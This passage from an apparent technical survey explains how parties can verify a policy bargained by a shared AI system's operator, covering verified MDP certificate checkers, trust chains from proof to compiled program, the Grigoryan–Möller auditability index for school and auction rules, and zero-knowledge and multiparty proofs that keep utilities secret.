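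The program the team verified also differs from the one people run. Abdulaziz and colleagues point out that the team translated LEDA's C++ checker by hand into C, or into a language designed for proofs in Isabelle, and verified the translation instead of the original.

### A verified checker for Markov decision processes

In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) built a verified checker for the kind of model the towns would use. It handles questions about how likely the system is to reach a target state, such as an empty reservoir, and how much reward or penalty the system accumulates before it gets there. In each case, the certificate bounds the smallest or largest value that any policy can achieve.

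A certificate for an upper bound lists one number per state. As in step 4, the checker computes what each action leads to on average and compares the result with the number for the current state. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that every certificate that passes gives true bounds. They also proved the standard results that the argument depends on.

#### Why undiscounted rewards need a ranking function

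These questions involve no discounting, which makes some certificates more complicated than those for the five-step check. Suppose a pump is in a state called "waiting" and can only keep waiting. Let $p$ be the probability that it ever reaches the state "finished". The usual equation is $p = p$, which every number satisfies, so a certificate claiming $p = 1$ would satisfy it even though the pump never finishes. With a discount factor of 1/2, the equation would be $p = p/2$, and only $p = 0$ would pass.

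Chatterjee and colleagues rule out such false solutions with a *ranking function*, a second number $r(s)$ for each state that limits its distance from the target. The target itself may have rank 0. For a lower bound that must hold under every policy, the rank of any other state must satisfy

$$r(s)\ge 1+\max_a\,\min_{s'} r(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that action $a$ can lead to. The waiting state would need $r\ge 1+r$, which is possible only if $r$ is infinite. The checker allows a positive lower bound on the probability only where the rank is finite, so it rejects the claim that $p=1$.

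The paper's own example has a state with two actions. One leads straight to the target. The other leads with equal probability to the target, to a dead end or back to the same state. The certificate claims that every policy reaches the target with probability at least 1/2. For the risky action the checker computes

$$\tfrac13\times 1+\tfrac13\times 0+\tfrac13\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12,$$

and for the direct one it gets 1, so the smaller value matches the claim. The target has rank 0 and is one step away under either action, so the state can have rank 1. The dead end has infinite rank, and its claimed probability is 0.

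Some questions require more information in the certificate, because a policy may be able to cycle indefinitely without reaching the target. To show that some policy reaches the target with high probability, the certificate has to identify actions that make progress toward it. The checker can often work out these actions from the claimed probabilities, so the certificate doesn't have to list a policy separately.

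The towns don't need any of this as long as they discount future rewards. If they instead added up undiscounted rewards until some event, such as the opening of a new dam, their checker would need ranks too.

#### Results on standard models

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, a widely used program for analyzing MDPs, and ran it on a standard benchmark collection and some additional models. Each run was limited to 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. Between them, an exact method and a floating-point method solved and certified 396 instances. The paper gives the total as 447, but the two groups it lists contain 366 and 71, which add up to 437.

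The 396 certificates seem to have passed Storm's own exact-arithmetic check, which has not been formally proved correct. Chatterjee and colleagues timed the verified checker separately, and with it, some additional runs exceeded the time or memory limit. In the other runs, the verified check roughly doubled the total time. The check took a few seconds for models with up to about $10^5$ states and usually less than 30 seconds for those with up to about $10^6$. Much of that time went into reading the files.

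Ordinary floating-point runs produced many invalid certificates. The method starts with bounds certain to be correct, such as 0 and 1 for a probability, and moves them closer together. In exact arithmetic, every intermediate table of numbers is a valid certificate, but a rounding error in one state can violate an inequality the certificate must satisfy. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up helped, as did mixing some of the old value into each new one so that the values change more slowly. The best floating-point version did both, giving the old value a weight of 5%.

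A rounding error therefore leaves the operator without a certificate, but it doesn't make a correct checker accept a false bound. The checks also helped the team find bugs in its additions to Storm.

### What a proof for bargaining would add

The MDP checker handles one objective at a time. Chatterjee and colleagues note that Baier and colleagues' certificates for several objectives came without a formally verified checker. Extending such a correctness proof to the Nash solution looks manageable because much of the theory already exists.

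Schäffeler and Abdulaziz formalized discounted MDPs in Isabelle. Their policies may use chance and depend on the whole history, so their theory has the right set $\Pi$. They define a policy's value using all the infinite sequences of states and actions that the policy could produce, while two earlier formalizations used a formula for each step's average reward. They proved that both definitions give the same number, so a reader can start from the one based on sequences, which is simpler.

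The theory has one reward function, so a proof for bargaining would apply the theory once to each party's rewards and once to the weighted sum of those rewards. The proof would then have to establish five things.

- *The values are right.* The equations in step 1 have exactly one solution, the policy's true values. The theory already contains this result.
- *$V$ is a cap.* Let $L(V)$ be the table that gives, for each state, the largest right-hand side in step 4. The test is then $V\ge L(V)$. Raising an entry of $V$ never lowers an entry of $L(V)$, so applying $L$ again and again gives $V\ge L(V)\ge L(L(V))\ge\dots$. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved that this sequence approaches the highest value any policy can reach, so $V$ is at least that high.
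- *Utilities add up.* A policy's value for the weighted sum of rewards equals the weighted sum of the parties' utilities.
- *The product is largest.* Step 5 and the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means give the bound on the product of gains.
- *The program computes with the right numbers.* The theory is about real numbers, while the program stores pairs of whole numbers, so the proof has to connect the two.

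Only the third and fourth points depend on there being several parties, and both take a few lines to prove on paper. A proof of Pareto-optimality can leave out the means and the disagreement point, but it must include a check that every weight is positive.

While writing a formal proof, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz found and fixed an error in a textbook proof that one standard method for solving MDPs is correct. They also showed that a fast floating-point program can do all the iterations except the last, which their verified program then carries out. This was much faster than using verified code throughout.

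### From the theorem to the running program

A proof in Isabelle is about a mathematical function, but a party runs a file of machine instructions. Turning the function into that file takes several steps, and the proof may not cover all of them.

Running the function inside the proof assistant avoids most of those steps, but it can be extremely slow. *Dandelion* (2022), which checks how closely a formula approximates functions such as sine, tried this in the proof assistant HOL4. The fractions grew so long that a single multiplication took up to six hours, so *Dandelion* compiles that part of the checker instead.

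Isabelle can export a function as a program in Standard ML, an ordinary programming language. The exporter follows the definitions closely, but it does not produce a theorem about the program it writes. An ordinary compiler then turns the program into machine code, also without a proof. Chatterjee and colleagues used this method.

CakeML, a language similar to Standard ML, closes both gaps. A translation tool turns each HOL4 function into a CakeML program and proves that the two behave the same way. The CakeML compiler is itself proved to produce machine code that behaves as the program does. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) describes a checker with a version in HOL4 and another in Coq, also a proof assistant. The HOL4 version was compiled through CakeML, which took around 90 minutes and produced a verified program. The Coq version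 went through the ordinary compiler for the language OCaml, and the paper calls the result unverified.

A correctness proof can extend to what the user sees, as it does for CakePB, a checker for problems made up of yes-or-no decisions. In *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing*, Ihalainen, Oertel and colleagues (2024) extended CakePB to confirm that a simplified problem has the same optimal value as the original. Their final theorem is that if the program prints the message that it has verified the result, the two files named on the command line contain problems with the same optimal value.

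| Link | MDP checker of Chatterjee and colleagues | CakePB as extended by Ihalainen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions in the theorem | people must read them | people must read them |
| Proof | kernel checks it | kernel checks it |
| Translation into a program | trusted | proved |
| Compiler | trusted | proved |
| Reading the problem files | trusted | proved |
| Converting the original description | trusted | proved |
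| Operating system and processor | trusted | trusted |

In the last row, the parties rely on assumptions about the machine instead of proofs. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains that a proof assistant's reliability also depends on the compiler, operating system and hardware it runs on. It describes an effort to extend formal proofs from the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, down to machine code. Parties can reduce the remaining risk by running the checker on different kinds of computers.

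#### Which files need a verified reader

An unverified file reader is harmless in some projects and dangerous in others. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) is about the smallest number of comparisons that a fixed sorting procedure needs for 11 or 12 items. Its checker is proved correct in Isabelle, but the program that reads the certificate is not. The paper doesn't include this reader in the trusted base, because the theorem holds for any certificate. If the reader garbles the file, the checker either rejects the result or accepts it because it happens to be another valid certificate.

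The same reasoning covers the tables of $v$ and $V$ in a bargaining certificate, but not the problem file. If the reader garbles a disagreement utility, the theorem still holds, but for a different problem from the one the parties posed. The sorting problem is stated in the theorem itself, so no file can change it, but a bargaining checker reads both the problem and the policy from files. The parties should therefore have a proof for the programs that read those two, but they don't need one for the program that reads the certificate.

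### Verified checking of all-or-nothing decisions

Proving the checker correct matters even more when decisions are all-or-nothing, because checkers for these problems have more rules and so more room for mistakes. The standard checker for VIPR, the certificate format of Cheung and colleagues, has no formal proof of correctness. Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* that the checker can accept a false claim of optimality.

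Their example has two yes-or-no decisions, each worth 1, so the best total is 2. The false certificate gives a solution with a total of 1 and derives from it that no total can exceed 1. That solution proves only that the best total is at least 1, but the checker reports that the certificate is valid. Wood and colleagues think an established solver is unlikely to produce such a file, but an operator who wanted to hide a better policy could write one by hand.

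They responded by defining precisely when a VIPR certificate is valid and translating the definition into a logical formula with no unknowns. They proved about 130 lemmas using Why3, a platform that passes proof tasks to several automatic provers. The main result is that the formula is true exactly when the certificate is valid. To check a certificate, a general-purpose logic solver evaluates the formula.

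The Why3 proof falls short of the theorem a party needs. It connects the formula to the rules, but the argument that the rules lead only to true claims is an ordinary written proof in the paper's appendix. The roughly 4,500 lines of C++ that turn a certificate into a formula have not been proved correct, and the user also has to trust the logic solver. Wood and colleagues suggest generating an executable checker directly from the Why3 work as a next step.

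CakePB has a complete proof of correctness, but running it can be slow. It can also check the stage in which a solver simplifies its input, which certificates from SCIP's exact mode generally don't cover. Ihalainen and colleagues tested this stage on 1,130 problems in which a solution must obey some rules and may break others for a penalty. The simplifier finished 1,073 of them while writing proofs, and the verified checker confirmed 991 within the limits on time and memory. Writing the proof added 46% to the running time on average, and checking took 113 times as long as simplifying on average. The five-step check takes much less work than finding the policy, but parties can't count on checking being so much easier for all-or-nothing problems.

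Like RPX, CakePB compares only a single optimal value, so a bargaining version would have to keep track of each party's utility.

#### Theorems instead of verdicts

CakePB prints a verdict, which can't be used as a step in a longer proof. *PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) presents a tool that reads the same kind of proof file and produces a theorem in Lean. The user can then combine that theorem with others, such as a proof that the inequalities in the file correctly represent the original question. The towns could use this to combine the certificate with a proof that the checker's arrays match the written model of the reservoir.

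PBLean has two modes with different trust requirements. In one, it writes out every step for Lean's kernel to check, which satisfies the de Bruijn criterion but quickly becomes too slow as problems grow. The test problems ask for the largest set of points in a network with no two connected. On a network of 29 points, this mode took about 20 seconds, and on networks of 37 or more it exceeded the one-minute limit.

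The other method is called *reflection*. Szeider proved once that a checking function written in Lean is sound, so Lean only has to run the function on each new file. Lean compiles the function to run it quickly, so the resulting theorem also depends on the assumption that Lean's compiler works correctly, which the kernel doesn't check. This version took about 200 seconds to handle a network of 101 points with a proof file of about 63,000 lines, while CakePB checked the same case in less than one second.

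A party that only wants to know whether to accept a policy would do better with a program like CakePB, which is faster and depends on less unverified software. Lean suits parties that also want to prove things about the model itself. For small cases, they could use the explicit method to avoid trusting the compiler.

### Where a proved checker can still mislead

A proof can't show that the parties wrote down the right definitions. In New South Wales, a proof could have shown that the counting software followed its written instructions even though those instructions were wrong.

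*Verification of E-Voting Algorithms in Dafny* (2025) presents a verified library of four voting methods, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One of the methods is the single transferable vote, a family of rules that includes the New South Wales count. The library is the core of working voting websites. The proofs cover selected properties of the result, called key postconditions, and the paper leaves further properties and fairness criteria to future work. "Verified" can therefore mean much less than "correct in every respect", so a party has to find out which properties were proved.

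A bargaining theorem might similarly be weaker than it looks. It might compare the policy only with deterministic alternatives, assume that the input is well formed, or start discounting a day late. Each of these would be visible in the theorem's statement, which is far shorter than the proof, but someone has to check the statement against the parties' agreement.

A checker's result can also depend on settings on the user's computer. *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* (2026) proves that a certain kind of stable outcome always exists when voters elect nine people. The proof relies on exact checkers written in Python, and the paper lists these checkers and Python's own arithmetic among the things a reader has to trust. Python programmers often write tests as "assertions", which a user can switch off with a single setting. A checker built on assertions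 would then skip its tests and could accept anything, so the paper's checkers are designed not to run under that setting.

The operator could also hand out a program that just prints "accept". Each party should therefore get the checker from a source it trusts, or build it from the published proof files, and compare its hash with those of the other parties' copies. It should also run the checker on its own computer rather than rely on the operator's reported result.

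A party that can afford both a proved checker and a separately written one has good reason to use them together. The proof rules out errors such as a loop that skips half the actions, which several programmers could make independently. A second team that works only from the written agreement, without seeing the formal definitions, may notice errors in them.

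## What a party can detect from its own data alone

Some parties will refuse to publish their utilities, because their disagreement utilities would show rivals how little they would accept. Suppose the operator therefore announces the rule but keeps every submission secret and publishes no certificate. Each party then knows only what it submitted and what it receives, though it can share this information with others.

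People sometimes find errors this way. In 2020, a mix-up in Boston's school administration kept many students from applying to the city's selective exam schools. A student's tutor discovered the error, which the administration's own audit missed. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) cites this case and a larger one from Chicago, and defines a measure of how many people have to pool their data to expose a wrong result.

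### The auditability index

Let $N$ people submit reports $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N)$, and let $\varphi_i(\theta)$ be what the announced rule $\varphi$ gives person $i$. A *deviation* is any feasible outcome $\omega$ that differs from $\varphi(\theta)$. It can result from a bug, a dishonest operator or several people cheating separately. A group $G$ *detects* the deviation if no reports from the people outside $G$ could explain what its members received. In symbols, for all possible reports $\theta'_{-G}$ of the others,

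$$\omega_i \ne \varphi_i(\theta_G, \theta'_{-G}) \quad \text{for some } i \in G.$$

The *auditability index* at $\theta$ is the size of the group needed for the deviation that is hardest to detect:

$$\max_{\omega \ne \varphi(\theta)} \; \min \bigl\{ |G| : G \text{ detects } \omega \bigr\}.$$

The *worst-case index* is the largest value this takes over all $\theta$. It is at most $N$, because all $N$ people together know every report and can rerun the rule.

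The index also affects how much data an outside auditor or a plaintiff needs. If the index is 2 and an auditor sees a random half of the files, the auditor has about a one in four chance of detecting any given deviation, because that takes two particular files. If the index is $N$, some deviations can't be detected when even one file is missing. In a lawsuit, a plaintiff can prove any deviation by revealing two people's data if the index is 2, but may have to reveal everyone's if it is $N$.

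### Two ways to assign school places

Two common rules for assigning students to schools have very different indices. Under both, students rank the schools, and each student has a priority score at each school. Under *Immediate Acceptance*, schools first consider the students who ranked them first and permanently admit those with the highest scores. Schools with places left then consider the students who ranked them second, and so on. Under *Deferred Acceptance*, admissions stay tentative. A rejected student applies to the next school on their list and can displace someone with a lower score, who then applies elsewhere.

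Immediate Acceptance has an index of 2. Suppose Ann and Ben both rank school X first and Ann has the higher score there, but the district gives X's only place to Ben. Ann can't detect the error alone, because someone with a higher score might also have ranked X first. If she and Ben compare their data, they can see that the place should not have gone to Ben, since they both ranked X first and her score is higher. *Auditability in School Choice*, by Grigoryan and Möller, proves that every deviation leaves such a pair. The proof takes the first round in which a student misses a place that the rule would have given them. Whoever holds that place instead either ranked the school lower or ranked it equally high and had a lower score.

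Deferred Acceptance has an index of $N$. The following example adapts their proof to three students and three schools with one place each.

- Ann ranks X first and Y second, Ben ranks Y first and X second, and Cem ranks Z first.
- At X, Ben has the highest score, then Cem, then Ann.
- At Y, Ann has the highest score, then Cem, then Ben.

Everyone should get their first choice. Instead, the district gives Y to Ann and X to Ben, so both needlessly get their second choice. Ann and Ben can't prove the assignment is wrong, even together, because Cem might have ranked X first and Z second. In that case, Cem would have taken X from Ann, Ann would have taken Y from Ben, and Ben would have taken X from Cem, leaving Cem with Z. Ann and Cem can't prove it either, because Ben might have ranked X first, and Ben and Cem can't because Ann might have ranked Y first. Only all three together can rule out every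 explanation that would make the assignment correct.

Grigoryan and Möller also study a family of rules between these two, which make admissions final after every $e$ choices. With $e = 1$ the rule is Immediate Acceptance, and for every larger $e$ the worst-case index is $N$. They also find that under Deferred Acceptance the index tends to be large for almost all sets of reports, so the example above is not unusual.

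Districts often publish each school's cutoff, the lowest score that gained admission. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (2022) describes publishing these cutoffs as a natural way to audit an allocation. But for Deferred Acceptance, Grigoryan and Möller show that the index stays at $N$ even if the district publishes the cutoffs, the full allocation and every student's ranking. Individual scores are still private, so a slightly different score for one missing student can explain the wrong result.

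### Auctions and profitable deviations

Auctions show the same contrast. Suppose three people submit sealed bids of 10, 7 and 4 for a painting. In a *first-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays 10. If the seller charges the winner any other amount, the winner can detect the error alone. If the seller gives the painting to the person who bid 7, that person and the one who bid 10 can expose the error together, so the index is 2.

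In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If there are three bidders and the second-highest bid is 7, but the seller charges 9, the winner can't prove the overcharge, because another bidder might have bid 9. Sharing bids with one of the other bidders doesn't help, since the third could still have bid 9. All three must share their bids to show that neither loser bid 9, so the index is $N$, the number of bidders.

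Charging 9 also earns the seller 2 more than the rules allow. Akbarpour and Li, whose 2020 work on *credible* auctions Grigoryan and Möller summarize, count only deviations that are optimal for the operator and require that a single participant be able to detect them. The second-price auction fails this standard, but the first-price auction does well. Giving the painting to a lower bidder would cost the seller money, so the only profitable deviation is to overcharge the winner, who would notice.

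This narrower standard suits a seller, who plainly wants money. But the operator of a shared AI system may favor one party, and the others may not know which. People also make mistakes that don't benefit them, as in the New South Wales vote count. A party to a bargain therefore has more reason to use the broader standard, which counts every deviation.

### Why one person is rarely enough

An index of 1 would be ideal, since someone could then expose any deviation without showing their data to anyone. Grigoryan and Möller prove that hardly any useful rule achieves this. For school places, there must always be one student whose own report determines which school they get, whatever the others submit. Once that student and school are removed, another student's report must determine which of the remaining schools they get, and so on. Who comes next may depend only on which schools are left.

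The problem already arises with three students, Ann, Ben and Cem, and three schools, X, Y and Z. Say Ben comes first. He may take any of the three schools, and only Ann and Cem are left to come second, so one of them must come second in at least two of the three cases. Say Ann comes second when Ben takes X and when he takes Y. In the first case, her report must leave exactly one of Y and Z possible for her, and in the second, exactly one of X and Z. If Z were possible, X and Y would both be impossible, and she would have no school when Ben takes Z. So Z must be impossible for Ann whatever she reports, even if it is her first choice and nobody else wants it.

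Votes between two options have a similar limit. If three of five people vote yes and the operator announces no, those three can prove the error together, but no two of them can. Majority voting has an index of $(N+1)/2$ for an odd number of voters, and Grigoryan and Möller prove that no other rule that ignores voters' identities has an index as low. Dictatorship is the only voting rule with an index of 1.

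*Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in the Allocation of Discrete Resources* defines "auditable" differently, using a condition from Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting. Among Pareto-efficient rules under which nobody gains by misreporting, the auditable ones are those under which no group can gain by misreporting together. One such rule has homeowners trade houses in cycles until nobody wants another trade. Under Grigoryan and Möller's definition, this rule's index is $N$. A party that hears that a rule is auditable should therefore ask which definition the speaker means.

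### Three parties and twelve units of water

Grigoryan and Möller do not apply their index to bargaining, so the calculations that follow are not theirs but a new application of their definition. Three parties share 12 units of water, some of which may go unspent. Each party values only its own share, at one unit of utility per unit of water, and all of them know this. Only the disagreement utilities are private, and all three are in fact 0. The Nash rule gives every party the same gain, so party $i$ receives

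$$x_i = d_i + \frac{12 - d_1 - d_2 - d_3}{3},$$

and the correct split is $(4, 4, 4)$.

A single party can detect very little. If party 3 receives only 2 units, that share may still be correct, because the other two may have disagreement utilities of 3 each. Party 3 can be sure of a deviation only if its share is no larger than its own disagreement utility, because the rule always gives every party a gain.

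Suppose the operator favors the first two parties and chooses $(5, 5, 2)$. Parties 1 and 3 can detect this together because they have the same disagreement utility, so the rule would give them equal shares whatever party 2 submitted. Parties 1 and 2 can't detect it, because the rule would also give them 5 each if party 3's disagreement utility were $-3$.

Party 3 therefore needs help from a party that gained from the deviation. Party 1 could refuse, or it could claim that its disagreement utility was 3, which would make a share of 5 look right. If Party 1 signed a commitment to its submission beforehand, it can't lie about the number, but it can still refuse to reveal it. The index is the number of people it takes to expose a deviation, assuming they all cooperate.

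The split $(3, 3, 3)$ is harder to detect, even though it wastes 3 units and leaves everyone worse off. Parties 1 and 2 can explain it by supposing that party 3 has a disagreement utility of 3 and receives 6 units. Every other pair can explain it the same way, so only all three parties together can detect the waste. With $N$ parties, an operator can take $\delta$ from each, and any $N-1$ of them can explain the loss by supposing that the remaining party's disagreement utility is $N\delta$ higher than it is. The Nash rule therefore has a worst-case index of $N$ here. Two parties out of three can't even establish that the result is Pareto-optimal, which is a weaker claim than that it is the Nash bargain. If the operator keeps the unallocated water, it also gains from the deviation that is hardest to detect, like the seller in the second-price auction.

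Nobody can gain by misreporting under Deferred Acceptance or the second-price auction, which partly makes up for their high index. The Nash rule lacks this advantage.

Parties can detect slightly more if they agree on which submissions are plausible. If everyone knows that no disagreement utility can be negative, parties 1 and 2 can detect $(5, 5, 2)$ as well. This knowledge doesn't help them detect $(3, 3, 3)$, because a positive disagreement utility would explain it.

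### What publishing the policy adds

If the operator publishes the whole split, anyone can add up the shares in $(3, 3, 3)$ and see that 3 units are missing. Publishing $(5, 5, 2)$ helps less. It shows parties 1 and 2 that party 3 gets 2, but a disagreement utility of $-3$ for party 3 would still explain that share.

| Split | Who can detect it if each party sees only its own share | Who can detect it if the split is public |
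|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 2) | party 3 together with party 1 or 2 | party 3 together with party 1 or 2 |
| (3, 3, 3) | only all three together | any party alone |

In this example, publication lowers the index from $N$ to 2 for any number of parties. If some water is missing, one party can detect it alone. If all the water is distributed but the split is wrong, at least two parties have unequal gains, which they can detect by comparing their disagreement utilities.

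This works only because everyone knows what each party values. Suppose parties 1 and 2 know nothing about party 3. It might be a conservation agency that wants the other two to take as little water as possible, with a utility of $-(x_1 + x_2)$ and a disagreement utility of $-9$. The Nash rule would then maximize

$$x_1\, x_2\, (9 - x_1 - x_2),$$

which is largest at $x_1 = x_2 = 3$. The wasteful split is the exact Nash solution of this imagined problem, so parties 1 and 2 can't rule it out even with the whole split in front of them.

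They could construct such an excuse for any MDP. Take a published policy that gives every party in a group of $n-1$ a gain, and let $w_i = 1/(v_i - d_i)$ be their weights from step 3 of the check. Suppose the missing party's reward function is

$$r_n(s,a) = -\sum_{i<n} w_i\, r_i(s,a)$$

and its disagreement utility is 1 less than its utility from the policy. Its weight is then 1, so the weighted rewards of all $n$ parties cancel out for every state and action. The certificate $V = 0$ passes steps 4 and 5 with exact equality, which makes the published policy a Nash solution.

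If reward functions are private and could take any form, no group that lacks one party's data can refute a policy that benefits every member of the group. In that case, publishing the policy leaves the index at $N$. A published policy is more useful to a party that also knows some limits on what the others could want, for example that each town cares only about its own water supply.

### How long a public explanation has to be

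The operator might instead post a short public explanation that each party can compare with its own data. *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski and Thomas, 2024) calculates how long such an explanation must be for school assignment, assuming that everyone already knows the priorities and that each applicant reads the same explanation without talking to the others.

Under Deferred Acceptance, the operator can tell all applicants where they are going by posting one cutoff per school. Each applicant gets the school they like best among those whose cutoff they meet. For 100 schools and 10,000 applicants, the list of cutoffs takes about 1,400 bits, or about 0.14 bits per applicant.

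But these cutoffs don't show that the assignment is correct. Gonczarowski and Thomas imagine an operator who sets them so high that no school admits anyone. Each applicant sees only that they missed every cutoff, so none can tell that the schools are empty.

For verification, they require that whenever the assignment is wrong, at least one applicant can tell from the message and their own preferences. They prove that such a message needs on the order of one bit per applicant, however few schools there are. A few bits per applicant are enough, far less than publishing every ranking would take. In the example, 10,000 complete rankings of 100 schools would take about five million bits. If applicants don't already know the priorities, the message has to be much longer.

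The proof uses a simple counting problem. Suppose 1,000 high-priority applicants each want either school T or school C, and 1,000 low-priority applicants all prefer C to a third school. C has 1,000 places, so the number of low-priority applicants it admits equals the number of high-priority applicants who chose T. The message has to include this number, say 500, in a form the applicants can verify.

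Now suppose the same message could serve for two different groups of 500 who chose T. Every high-priority applicant would have to accept it in both situations. Because each applicant knows only their own choice, they would also all accept it if everyone in either group chose T. But then more than 500 people would have chosen T, and the message would be false. So each possible group of 500 needs its own message. There are about $10^{299}$ such groups, so the message needs about 995 bits, nearly one for each high-priority applicant.

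The same argument applies to the Nash rule. In the water example, the operator could post a single number, the common gain of 4, and each party would add it to its own disagreement utility to find its share. If the operator posted 3 instead, no party could tell from its own data. To verify the number, the parties need to know the sum of the disagreement utilities. If each of $N$ parties has a disagreement utility of either 0 or 1, this is the same counting problem, so the message again needs about $N$ bits.

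The parties can therefore learn what they will get from a statement such as "every party gains 4 units", but they can't use it to check that the result is right. With three parties, a full explanation would be short enough for the operator to give, but it would reveal the data that the parties wanted to keep private. In the counting problem, each message fits only one group of 500, so anyone who reads it can work out what every high-priority applicant chose. Cryptographic proofs can avoid this, but they rely on assumptions about how much computing power a cheater has.

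## Proofs of optimality that keep utilities secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that a statement holds, which reveals nothing else. It would let any single party confirm a bargained policy without seeing anyone else's utilities. The operator would prove this statement:

> I know reward functions and disagreement utilities that match the published commitments, and a certificate for them, such that all five checks pass.

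The world model, the policy, the tolerance and the signed commitments are public. The reward functions, the disagreement utilities and the whole certificate stay secret. A party checks that the statement includes its own commitment, then runs a short program to verify the proof. The operator can't make up utilities that suit its policy, because the signed commitments have already fixed them.

The statement can include further conditions, for example that every disagreement utility lies between 0 and 10. The parties have to agree on such limits in advance because, with the files secret, they can't spot an absurd submission by reading it.

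### Turning the five steps into constraints

Before the operator can prove the statement, a program has to translate it into equations. *Spain* (DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form. Each equation, or *constraint*, multiplies two sums of variables and sets the result equal to a third sum. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so numbers wrap around when they reach it. Modulo 101, for example, 60 plus 50 is 9.

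Each value equation in step 1 translates into a single constraint. The policy and the transition probabilities are public, so the equation only adds up secret numbers multiplied by known ones.

Step 3 needs more care because it divides. Modulo 101, the number 76 behaves like 1/4, since $4 \times 76 = 304$ leaves a remainder of 1, but 76 is useless for comparing sizes. The operator can avoid fractions by choosing a whole number $K$ and whole-number weights $W_i$ with

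$$W_i\,(v_i - d_i) = K \text{ for every party } i.$$

Steps 4 and 5 then use $W_i$ in place of $w_i$, and step 5 caps $V(s_0)$ at $nK + \sum_i W_i d_i$. In the reservoir example, both towns gain 4, so $K = 4$, both weights are 1, and the cap changes from 2.5 to 10.

The inequalities take the most constraints to prove, because numbers in modular arithmetic have no natural order. To show that $x \ge y$, the operator writes $x - y$ in binary. One constraint per digit, $b(1-b) = 0$, forces the digit to be 0 or 1, and one more forces the digits, weighted by powers of 2, to add up to $x - y$. Comparing two 64-bit numbers therefore takes 65 constraints.

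The skewed policy, which plays A with probability 0.8, fails here. With $K = 6$, its weights are 1 and 3, and step 5 allows a cap of at most 14, but action B needs a cap of at least 30. The difference is $14 - 30 = -16$, which is 85 modulo 101. If the parties allow only five binary digits, the largest possible number is 31, so no valid digits add up to 85.

For two parties, 100 states and ten actions, the five steps take about 67,000 constraints. Another 150,000 or so keep the secret numbers small enough that no sum wraps around unnoticed. The proof also has to show that the rewards match the commitments, which can take more constraints than everything else combined. SHA-256 scrambles individual bits, so it takes more than 20,000 constraints for every 64 bytes. A file of 1,000 rewards at eight bytes each would need over two million. Parties that plan to use such a proof should choose a type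 of commitment designed for it.

### From constraints to a short proof

The operator first commits to all its secret numbers. Let $e_j$ be the difference between the two sides of constraint $j$, which is zero if the constraint holds. Now consider the polynomial

$$e_1 + e_2 x + e_3 x^2 + \dots + e_m x^{m-1}.$$

If every constraint holds, the polynomial is zero for every $x$. If any constraint fails, it is zero for at most $m-1$ values of $x$. With 220,000 constraints and a 255-bit prime, a randomly chosen $x$ misses the failure with probability below one in $10^{70}$. One test at a random point can therefore replace 220,000 separate tests. Proof systems differ in how they carry out this test on committed numbers while sending very little data.

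The operator must not be able to choose $x$, so the program computes it by hashing the commitments. Anyone can repeat that calculation, and the operator doesn't have to exchange messages with each party.

Random masks keep the numbers secret. Suppose the operator wants to show that it knows the number $y$ inside a commitment. It commits to a random number $u$, the mask, then receives a challenge $e$ and answers with $u + ey$. If $y = 2$, $u = 57$ and $e = 10$, the answer is 77. An observer learns nothing about $y$ from this, because $y = 3$ and $u = 47$ would give the same answer. But someone who could answer two different challenges for the same $u$ must know $y$, since the difference between the answers divided by the difference between the challenges is $y$.

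### Proving the certificate instead of the computation

The operator could instead prove that it ran the optimizer correctly, but that would take far more computation. *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs* (a SNARK is a type of short proof), by Angel, Blumberg and colleagues, tried this with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. Translating the algorithm into a form the proof could use produced over a million multiplications for a problem with three variables and three equations. The translation has to allow for the largest number of rounds the algorithm might need, even if it usually stops early. It also has to handle memory locations that depend on earlier results, and arithmetic with fractions.

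A proof of the run would also be less useful because, as DeStefano and colleagues point out, showing that a program ran does not show that the program is right. The proof would still verify if the optimizer had a bug, so the optimizer would be back in the trusted computing base.

In 2022, Angel and colleagues presented Otti, a compiler that translates the check of a certificate instead. One example maximizes $3x + 4y$ subject to $x + 2y \le 14$, $3x - y \ge 0$ and $x - y \le 2$, with neither variable negative. The best choice is $x = 6$ and $y = 4$, with a value of 34. Multiplying the first inequality by 7/3 and the third by 2/3, then adding them, gives $3x + 4y \le 34$, so no other choice has a higher value. Otti writes a checker with eleven comparisons and translates only that. An ordinary solver finds the solution and the multipliers, and how it finds them doesn't have to be proved.

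On standard test problems, the largest linear program had 2,750 variables and produced 3.6 million constraints. Solving it and making the proof took less than six seconds, and the proof was 81 kilobytes. The older approach could handle at most five variables, and even those required more than 3.6 million constraints. Checking a proof took less than a second in every case. Making a proof took about 40 times as long, on average, as solving the problem without one. At these speeds, the 220,000 constraints for the five steps should take a few seconds at most, not counting the commitments. Otti rounds fractions and treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the parties' tolerance $\epsilon$ would have to allow for that.

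### Hiding utilities from the operator

In Otti, whoever makes the proof sees all the data. A zero-knowledge proof therefore hides the first town's disagreement utility from the second town but not from the operator, who could pass it on. Hiding it from the operator as well requires *secure multiparty computation*, in which several computers solve a problem together without any of them seeing the input.

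A common method is to hide each number as the height of a straight line at $x = 0$. To share the number 2 among three computers, the town picks a random slope, say 30, and sends each computer one height of the line $2 + 30x$ as its share. The heights at $x = 1$, 2 and 3 are 32, 62 and 92. (The real calculation is again modulo a prime.) A computer can learn nothing about the number from its own share, but any two computers can work it out by combining theirs. To add two secret numbers, each computer just adds its own shares. To multiply them, the computers have to exchange messages, which makes long calculations slow.

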